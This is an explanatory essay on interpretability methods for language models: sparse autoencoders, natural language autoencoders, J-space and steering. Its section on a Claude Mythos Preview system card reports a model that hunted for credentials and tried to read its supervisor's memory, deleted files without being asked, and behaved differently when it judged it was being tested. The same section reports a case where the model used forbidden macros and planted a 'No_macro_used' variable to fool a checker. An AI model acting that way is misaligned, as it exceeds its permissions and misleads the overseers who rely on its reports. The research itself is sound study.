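Nobody has a full list of the features in a real model, so researchers can't count how many an autoencoder misses. Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the tests with frozen autoencoders, instead made synthetic activations from a known list of features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. To match the data, they gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

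When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of activations, so the number can vary between activations. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

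Some things are far more common than others in real text, so the researchers ran a more realistic version in which the features' frequencies varied from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them frequent ones.

With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent. If each autoencoder found the most common features, TopK had directions for nearly all the features present in a typical activation, and the others had directions for little more than half. Yet their explained variance was the same, so explained variance can't be used to measure how many of a model's features an autoencoder has found.

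The percentages probably don't carry over to language models. Real features aren't random directions that occur independently, and packing 20 active features into 100 dimensions creates a lot of interference. But autoencoders for real models also seem to miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in their autoencoder with 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

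Autoencoders may favour features that are neither very rare nor very common, partly because the sparsity penalty works against those present almost everywhere. Many things with everyday names occur about that often, so a set of latents could look more familiar than the model it came from, even if the model contained nothing very strange.

### Dividing the error

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as autoencoders grow, but their best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Some error might therefore remain however many latents researchers add. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate this error from the error due to features that a larger autoencoder would learn.

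Different failures of a sparse autoencoder leave different kinds of error. Suppose an activation has three entries, none of them negative, and an autoencoder rebuilds the first two perfectly but has no latent for the third. The error is (0, 0, x₃), which we can compute by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix. Now suppose the autoencoder does have a latent for the third entry but sets it to zero below some threshold. The error in that entry is x₃ below the threshold and zero above it, and no fixed matrix can reproduce that. Features that the autoencoder hasn't learned should mostly produce errors that a fixed matrix can predict from the activation.

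Engels and colleagues looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

x − x̂ = Bx + remainder

They did this for autoencoders trained on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the matrix on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000. The matrix typically predicted about half of the variation in the error, though this ranged from 15 to 72 percent depending on the layer and the autoencoder. They could predict the size of the error from the activation even better, often accounting for over 90 percent of its variation. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

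The reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but the matrix captured more than this shrinkage. If it had captured only shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

In the middle layers studied most closely, adding latents while keeping the number of active latents fixed shrank the predictable part of the error but left the rest about the same size. In some other layers, the rest also shrank a little. If the trend in the middle layers continues, much larger autoencoders will still have this remaining error.

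Engels and colleagues tested in three ways whether the remainder differs from the predictable part:

- Predicting its size: If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length is roughly the sum of their squared strengths. If each feature also has a typical strength whenever it is present, this sum is nearly a linear function of the activation. Across 329 autoencoders, a linear formula predicted the squared length of the remainder notably less well than that of the predictable part.
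- Training new autoencoders on each part: A new autoencoder explained about 46 percent of the variance in the predictable part and 41 percent in the remainder. Labels for latents from the remainder scored about 5 percentage points lower.
- Restoring each part to the model: Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

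The size test and the new autoencoders suggest that the remainder contains fewer unlearned features. But the 5-point gap is small, and a new autoencoder still explained about two fifths of the remainder. The readable latents found in the remainder don't prove that it contains learned features, since autoencoders also find readable latents in networks with random weights.

Restoring the parts is more informative, because adding back something the model doesn't use wouldn't improve its predictions. The remainder therefore affects the output, but some of it may consist of the autoencoder's mistakes. If a latent is active when it shouldn't be, the error contains whatever cancels it, so restoring the error improves predictions without adding any of the model's own features. Engels and colleagues tried a better procedure for choosing active latents. It reduced the total unexplained variance by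 3 to 5 percent but left the remainder almost unchanged, so poor choices of latent probably aren't the main cause.

Even a small reconstruction error could do great harm if it pushed the activation in a particularly bad direction. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that inserting reconstructions damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. Engels and colleagues describe two later studies that replaced the random changes with changes along the difference between two real activations. With this comparison, the extra harm disappeared.

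Autoencoder errors do about as much damage as an equally large step in a direction along which real activations vary. This seems a fairer comparison than a step in a random direction, because most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are unlike anything the model normally computes. The errors are therefore not uniquely harmful, but we can't treat them as harmless noise.

### An autoencoder for medicine

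If dark matter contains ordinary concepts too rare to get a latent, training an autoencoder on one subject should recover some of them. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders only on medical text, using about 195,000 examples, mostly medical exam questions. They compared these with general autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma 2.

The medical autoencoders explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than the general ones, and a fixed matrix could predict less of their remaining error. We would expect this if many of the missing features had been medical concepts that the general autoencoders had too few latents to represent.

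The latents also seemed to represent ordinary medical concepts. O'Neill and colleagues printed labels such as "Taste Sensations", "Infectious Mononucleosis" and "Femur in Orthopedic Injuries". For a general autoencoder, the printed labels included "The term 'often'" and one for the articles "a" and "an". The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show what share of either set is medical. But the example labels scored above 0.9 for both autoencoders, so a test of label quality would hardly have revealed that the general one missed most of the medical content.

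O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder of reasonable size can learn all the features that a narrow subject requires. Their results don't establish this, because some error remained and was harder to predict from the activation than before. The results do show that dark matter depends on the text as well as the model. O'Neill and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues, whose autoencoders had no features for refusing a request when trained on general text, but did when trained on chat conversations. A concept can therefore be missing from an autoencoder just because researchers trained it on the wrong text.

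### What the missing part could be

Dark matter could contain several different things, and each would behave differently in these experiments.

| What is missing | If researchers add latents or specialise | If they restore it to the model | If they train new latents on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but ordinary concepts | The error shrinks | Predictions improve | Most latents are readable |
| Structure that is not a set of directions | Some error remains | Predictions improve | Latents capture fragments and may change between runs |
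| Noise | The error remains | Little changes | Few labels pass a fair test |
| Unfamiliar concepts | The error shrinks if each concept has a direction | Predictions improve | Latents recur but no label fits |

The medical results and the missing London boroughs suggest that rare but ordinary concepts make up part of the predictable error. Such concepts explain the rest of the error less well, since it barely shrank when researchers added latents. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain a dense component of noise that autoencoders can't compress. Such a component may exist, but a large part of the remaining error can't be noise that has no effect on the model's output, because restoring it improved predictions.

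A different kind of structure is therefore a good candidate for at least some of the remainder. Some researchers distinguish a strong feature hypothesis from a weak one. On the strong hypothesis, a model represents everything as directions with one meaning each, so a long enough list of labelled features would describe it completely. The weak hypothesis is only that some things are represented as directions. Engels and colleagues cite Lewis Smith's argument that the evidence supports only the weak hypothesis. Finding a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge can't settle this, since some such latents would exist under either hypothesis.

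The strong hypothesis fails if a model stores some concepts as shapes, such as circles. In earlier work, Engels and other colleagues found circular representations in two language models. Suppose a model arranges the hours of the day around a circle. Two directions are enough to describe the circle, but neither stands for a particular hour. An autoencoder might represent the circle with latents for "around noon", "late evening" and so on. Each latent could be readable, but a list of them wouldn't show that 11 p.m. is next to midnight, so familiar concepts can produce dark matter too.

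The strong hypothesis also fails if some of a model's knowledge is never represented in its activations. English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball", though few could state the rule. A language model might get the order right through many small tendencies in its weights, without any feature for the rule. Similarly, the model can list the missing London boroughs, but some of them may have no direction for a larger autoencoder to find. If such knowledge exists, it isn't even in the dark matter, and analyzing activations alone won't give a complete list of the model's knowledge.

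Unfamiliar concepts are the hardest to test for. Researchers would have to find latents in the dark matter that recur in separate runs, improve the model's predictions, and fit none of the labels that people and language models try. Engels and colleagues tested labels on 1,000 random latents from each part of the error. The small difference in average scores can't distinguish unfamiliar concepts from fragments of ordinary ones, so the results are compatible with many unfamiliar concepts or none.

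### Why simple features take up more space

Even when a model uses two features equally, one may be much easier to find. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, where one answer was a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network answered both questions perfectly on new examples. Yet just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the activations and the complicated one for only about 5 percent.

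This happened partly because the network learned the simple feature first. When researchers trained it on the complicated feature beforehand, the gap narrowed. A network can also compute a complicated feature, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, in several ways that leave different patterns in its activations. This spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions.

Lampinen and colleagues discuss other methods, such as principal component analysis, which looks for the directions with the most variance. But a sparse autoencoder also learns by reducing squared error, so missing a feature with 5 percent of the variance would add about a tenth as much error as missing one with 50 percent. If simple features also account for more of the variance in language models, autoencoders will tend to capture them before complicated features that matter just as much. A short label probably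 suits a simple feature better, although simple features don't necessarily match human concepts and people do have words for complicated things. This bias could therefore make the extracted part of a model look more readable than the rest.

The bias also affects comparisons between networks. Networks trained only on complicated tasks sometimes had activations more similar to those of networks trained on simpler tasks than to those of other networks trained on the same tasks. Two networks with similar activations may therefore share mainly simple features. This makes overall similarity weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which also covers complicated concepts. The bias also means that networks that compute the same thing can have dissimilar activations, so low similarity is weak evidence against convergence.

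### Turning activations into text

Sparse autoencoders describe an activation with a fixed set of latents, most of which get only a short label. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried using whole paragraphs instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a text of up to a few hundred words. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction:

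activation x → text → rebuilt activation x̂

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the original passages. The text then typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Further training for reconstruction raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for sparse autoencoders, partly because the researchers scaled every activation to the same length. Still, a few hundred words of English can carry most of the information needed to rebuild an activation. The percentage was still rising slowly with training, so it may be possible to put the missing 20 to 40 percent into words too.

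This may be weaker support for shared concepts than it looks, because the text could help the reconstructor without describing any concept that the model uses. If the verbalizer copied out the whole passage that produced the activation, the reconstructor could recover almost the same activation by processing the passage again, since it contains the same early layers as the original model. The explained variance would be close to 1, but we would have learned nothing about the concepts involved. The verbalizer's text is too short to copy many of the passages in full, but it sometimes quotes from them, and a good summary could have a similar effect.

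The two copies might also develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished system by paraphrasing its texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

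Removing contradictory claims from the texts harmed reconstruction more. The researchers expected this because removing claims also removes information, so they don't regard the result as clear evidence of a code. But if contradictory statements help to rebuild an activation, the reconstructor may use the sentences more like a collection of hints, and it probably doesn't rely on each one being a true description.

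Many of the sentences are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the text named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than details, and when they reappeared at neighbouring tokens. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect varied too much to identify which claims were false.

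These checks cover only claims about the passage, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about the model's reasoning, such as that it suspects a test, can't be checked this way, but researchers can change the text and see how the model's output changes. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot, and the text indicated that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, which is evidence that the text described a real plan, but not that its other claims were true.

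Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes a test in which an AI investigator tried to discover a hidden motivation that Anthropic had trained into a model. The investigator had no access to the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with these texts and less than 3 percent of the time without them. The texts therefore contain some information that other tools miss, but they are far from a transcript of the model's thoughts. Anthropic recommends reading them for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

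### The J-space

Anthropic's other method looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calls it the Jacobian lens. For every token in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation h at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

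J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores gives one direction per token. Averaging over many texts matters because a direction that leads to "orange" in a single sentence may do so only because of that sentence. If it does so across many texts, it is more likely to represent something the model can express in general.

Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The researchers call the activations that can be built from such small combinations the J-space, and approximate each activation by the nearest point in it. At every layer, these approximations account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Even for a direction that represents a particular concept, typically only 6 to 7 percent of the variance lies in the J-space.

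The small part of a concept's representation that lies in the J-space has a large effect on what the model reports, another case where explained variance is a poor guide to importance. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to replace the item with another by changing its representation. When they used only the part of the new concept in the J-space, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. When they used the much larger part outside the J-space, scaled to the same strength, this happened in 5 percent.

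The J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of an activation, compared with 60 to 80 percent for natural language autoencoders, because the two methods measure different things. The J-space contains only what the model is ready to output as individual words, whereas a natural language autoencoder can use a paragraph to describe the passage, its style and what might come next. The J-space's small share therefore doesn't imply that the rest of the activation can't be put into words.

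A model can also use a familiar concept that is outside the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they asked it to predict that word, it predicted an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the leading words in the J-space. When they asked what part of speech would come next, it was. Sonnet used the grammatical category both times, so the absence of its name in the first case didn't make it an alien concept.

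The model seems to do most of its work without the J-space. According to Anthropic, it doesn't need the J-space to speak fluently, use correct grammar or recall simple facts. When the researchers suppressed the J-space's most active directions, the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on problems that required several unspoken steps dropped sharply, nearly to zero when they suppressed the most directions. We therefore can't assume that a model relies mostly on the concepts it can name.

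The method is also biased towards readable results, because it describes every activation by ranking words from the vocabulary and would return a list of words even for a random activation. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists were mostly meaningless. In later layers, the experiments with replaced concepts show that the words often reflect something the model uses. The basic method has only one direction per token, so it can miss any concept that takes a phrase to express. The researchers' extensions cover some phrases, but a concept with no name in any language would still have no entry of its own.

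## Whether models use labelled features as people use concepts

Someone who has the concept of danger can recognise dangerous things and also responds to them, for example by slowing down. Precision and recall measure only the recognition. Freiesleben's second condition covers the response, requiring that if part of a network represents a concept, changing that part should change how the concept affects the network's output.

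Researchers usually test this by steering. They add a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation at every token and let the model continue:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α raises the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers can also set a latent to zero to test whether the model's output on that text depended on it.

Measuring a latent's activity can't replace these tests, because activity poorly predicts the latent's influence. Ronge and colleagues cite a footnote in the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet that compared two ways of predicting the effect of deleting a latent. An estimate based on the latent's effect on the output predicted this much better than its activity did.

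### Steering that works

In 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public use a version of Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which the model said suited the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, the model also wrote as if it were the bridge.

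The pelican answer included the bridge's colour and cables as well as its name, so the direction is connected to at least some of what the model has learned about the bridge. But people who have the concept also know when to leave it out, whereas the model brought up the bridge where it was irrelevant and even claimed to be it. Because the latent was turned up far above its normal strength, we learn more about what the direction is connected to than about what it normally does.

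Suppressing a latent when a prompt requires the concept is closer to Freiesleben's test. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence about an important part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil, and it continued with "100% Arabica coffee". When they suppressed their coffee latent, it wrote "100% natural" and then discussed vitamins and protein. Three abstract latents also behaved as labelled. Raising one for regret and sadness made Llama continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. Another filled the output with "would have", and a third turned a description of photosynthesis into a list.

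Ronge and colleagues picked these cases, and broader comparisons have given conflicting results. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, autoencoders were among the least effective. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that latents can do about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that was one of the stronger methods in AxBench. This result depends on selecting labels by a different method from the one used on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents. So some of the earlier failures were probably due to the labels rather than to latents that couldn't steer the model.

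### Coffee and coffins

A latent in layer 29 of Llama is labelled "references to coffee", but it activates on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the start of a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". Without steering, Llama's continuation was about a coffin. When they suppressed the latent, Llama used words like "casket" instead.

The model could still describe the funeral, so it still had the concept and had lost only a word. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the latent represents the token "coff", regardless of which word it begins. Similarly, a latent labelled as about Morocco responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on a photographer's exposure settings. When the researchers suppressed it, Llama wrote that a photographer can change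 "the way a picture looks".

In all three cases, steering agreed with the activity and contradicted the label. This counts against the labels, but it also shows that steering can correct them. The coffin latent lies near the end of a 32-layer network, shortly before the next token is chosen, so latents for pieces of spelling are perhaps less surprising there. The coffee latent, which behaved as expected, came from layer 18.

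Layer 18 has four other latents whose labels mention coffee. To test whether the five differ as their labels suggest, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each one, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the latent about cafés and coffee culture. They expected each latent to respond to its own phrases more strongly than the other four did. Two of the five did so, and one would be expected to by chance. On the phrases chosen for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", the latent with that label scored 0.48, while one labelled "coffee and coffee-related experiences" scored 3.38.

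The drinks latent depended on the surrounding words. It was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". A person who confused drinks with whatever follows "cup of" would not have the concept of a drink. But the autoencoder may also have split one broader coffee feature into the five latents, and the labelling model may then have described each as if it had its own subject.

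### Strength, layer and side effects

The same latent can have different effects at different strengths. Llama normally completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. When Ronge and colleagues raised a tennis latent, the answer became soccer at a coefficient of 1 and tennis at 2. A latent about coffee and health produced coffee at 5 and "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and by 8 the output was becoming ungrammatical.

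The intermediate switch to soccer may be weak evidence. Llama's output is partly random, so a small change to its activations in almost any direction could have replaced baseball with another sport. Ronge and colleagues show only one continuation for each strength. To rule this out, they would have to generate many continuations and compare them with the effects of random directions of the same length.

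Steering also worked best in the middle layers of the network. It caused chaotic output in early layers and did little in late ones. The useful range of strengths seems narrow. The Hugging Face user dlouapre tried to repeat the bridge demonstration with an Eiffel Tower latent in a Llama model, and found that the best steering strength was about half the size of the layer's typical activation.

In 2024, Anthropic steered a model using 29 features related to social bias, looking for a range of steering strengths that would change the model's outputs without damaging its general abilities. It called the results mixed. Steering coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly affected the model's score on a test of general knowledge, but Ronge and colleagues reply that a feature with no effect at all would also leave the score unchanged.

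Steering a latent may also change things its label doesn't mention. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes single-feature steering as "rarely clean", because it also changes other features. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in models that had only been pretrained, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models. Goyal and Daumé point out that researchers have seldom tested whether steering changes only the intended property.

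Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, criticise the usual practice of checking a label by steering one latent at one strength. They varied the strength and compared single latents with groups of latents and with random directions. Some latents were labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because they were most active where a model writes about being an AI. The label described when these latents were active but not what steering them eventually produced, which was a contemplative tone in Alibaba's Qwen3 and a collective "we" in Gemma 2.

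Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found three latents that could substitute for each other. Suppressing any one of them left the model's work on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced that work to placeholder text. In tests that delete one latent at a time, a latent may therefore seem unimportant only because others take over. Removing the whole group can damage so much that we can't attribute the result to one concept.

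Steering can also fail for trivial reasons, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an experiment on a toy model with known features, where a latent matched a feature but pointed the opposite way. The first version of the code steered in the wrong direction. Because the toy model's last step sets negative values to zero, the measured effect was exactly zero, even though the latent did affect the feature.

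### A latent for unsafe code

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's safety, describes an effect that is harder to interpret. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials and said so. When the user replied that it had managed before, the model searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was intermittently active throughout and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

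The researchers then steered this latent and reran the episode. Strongly raising it made the search for credentials much rarer, often because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. If the latent simply promoted unsafe code, raising it should have made the search more common. Suppressing the latent also made the search rarer, but without refusals. The model worked on the task by ordinary means and didn't consider reading the memory.

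In some other settings, raising such latents moderately made misbehaviour more common, and raising them further led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the latents both represent the risky action, which makes it more available to the model, and carry a negative connotation, which triggers a refusal at high strength.

This seems to me too easy a result to count against the label.

People often drop a plan when they realise how dangerous it is, and they also won't carry out a dangerous plan that never occurs to them. The label describes what the latent is about, and a concept of danger can affect behaviour in both ways. The refusals are the best evidence for the label because the model gave safety as its reason for refusing.

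If both more and less misbehaviour fit the label, neither result tests the explanation. To test it, researchers would have to predict the strength at which caution takes over. Anthropic also supports the negative connotation by noting that the ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all for negative, agitated emotions, such as "disgusted", but the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13.

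Directions for emotions, which Anthropic derived from stories about characters who feel each emotion, had even less obvious effects. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Positive emotion directions were also more active just before destructive actions when there was no steering, which makes it less likely that the effect was an artefact of steering. Anthropic hadn't expected the effect, and suspects a parallel with people, who tend to brood and hesitate when they feel bad.

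A latent's role can also change while its label stays the same. Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Information present and information used

Probes have the same problem, because they may detect information that the network never uses.

Elazar and colleagues addressed this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) by removing the information and observing what the model could still do. If a probe reads a property along a direction w of length 1, researchers can erase that direction from the activation:

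x′ = x − (w · x)w

Removing an activation's component along w, the direction a simple probe reads, stops that probe from working. Researchers then train another probe, erase its direction too, and repeat until no simple probe does better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues did this with grammatical properties in BERT and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not predict how much BERT depended on that property.

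Erasing directions can also remove other information that lies along them. Elazar and colleagues compared the damage with the damage from erasing the same number of random directions. This controls for how much was removed, but not for which other properties were removed too.

The Mythos system card contains a recent test of the same distinction. Anthropic examined whether the model represents that it is being tested, and whether that representation affects its behaviour. To answer the first question, researchers used a verbalizer like the one in natural language autoencoders to describe the model's activations in words, and had a language model read the descriptions. In simulated safety audits, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly without any mention of it in the output. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, about 0.3 percent did.

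In the second part of the study, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognises a test. They subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other to get a direction, then suppressed it. They did the same for two related ideas, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned tests less often, as expected from the labels, and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it. Control directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or non-significant effects.

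So the model does seem to use this information much as people do, who also behave better when they think someone is checking. In another case, the model had to do a task without macros, used them anyway, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Descriptions of its activations mentioned fooling a checker, which established that the information was present, but Anthropic did not test whether it influenced what the model wrote.

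### Neurons for dogs and cats

A person's concepts are also related to each other. People judge a dog to be more like a cat than like a daffodil, and know that dogs and cats are both animals. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the neurons of Pythia language models reflect these relations.

For each concept, they used 400 sentences about it, written by a language model, and 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They treated every neuron as a detector for the concept and scored how well its activity separated the two sets. The score, average precision, is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.29 for a random one, since 400 of the 1,400 sentences are about the concept. They counted a neuron as an expert if it scored above 0.5. They measured the similarity of two concepts by the overlap between their sets of experts, calculated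 the same way as Karne's overlap between sets of latents.

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared these overlaps with people's ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. The rank correlation, which measures whether two lists put the pairs in the same order, was 0.70 for the smallest model and 0.79 for the largest. Agreement between people was 0.84. After a single step of training, the correlation was not significant, so the match comes from learning.

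Of the neurons that were experts for all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 percent were also experts for "animal". Across ten categories, the figure ranged from 32 percent for occupations to 76 percent for sports, compared with at most 15 percent in two baselines.

These results are strong, but shared wording in the texts could explain much of them. Sentences about dogs tend to mention fur, owners and vets, as do sentences about cats, so a neuron that responds to those words would count as an expert for both concepts. People's ratings probably follow much the same associations. The smallest model also averaged only 27 percent on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a network can arrange concepts roughly as people do without being able to use them well.

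Fedzechkina and colleagues also chose the concepts beforehand, all of them ordinary human ones, so their method, like probes, can't detect concepts the researchers didn't choose. A high correlation therefore shows that human concepts have human-like relations inside the model, but not how much else the model represents.

### What an effect on the output leaves open

Steering can show that a direction affects the output, and a comparison with random directions can show that the effect is specific to it, but neither can show that the feature has the same boundaries as a human concept. Ronge and colleagues raised a latent labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" and asked Llama for an example of a bird. The answer changed from a hummingbird to an American robin at each of three steering strengths. A latent for birds in general, for common birds or for birds that people see in parks could have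 this effect. To tell these apart, researchers would have to return to Freiesleben's first condition and check which birds activate the latent.

Steering a model with a feature does not show that the model draws the same inferences as people do from the labelled concept. A feature that only made words about coffee more likely would still lead the model to name coffee as its favourite drink. A better test would replace one concept with another and ask questions that mention neither. If researchers replaced the penguin feature with the sparrow feature, the model should change its answer about whether the animal can fly but not about whether it lays eggs.

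The paper on Claude 3 Sonnet comes closer to showing that a model uses a latent as people use a concept. Ronge and colleagues recount that when the model was given the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", latents for Kobe Bryant, Los Angeles, California and capitals were active as it worked out the answer, although the sentence names neither the city nor the state. They object that this shows the latents were active together, but not how they interacted. In the paper, Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had few examples with intermediate steps this easy to interpret. To show that the California latent has the role of the concept, researchers would need to change it for each of many questions that depend on the state in different ways, such as questions about its coast, laws and neighbours.
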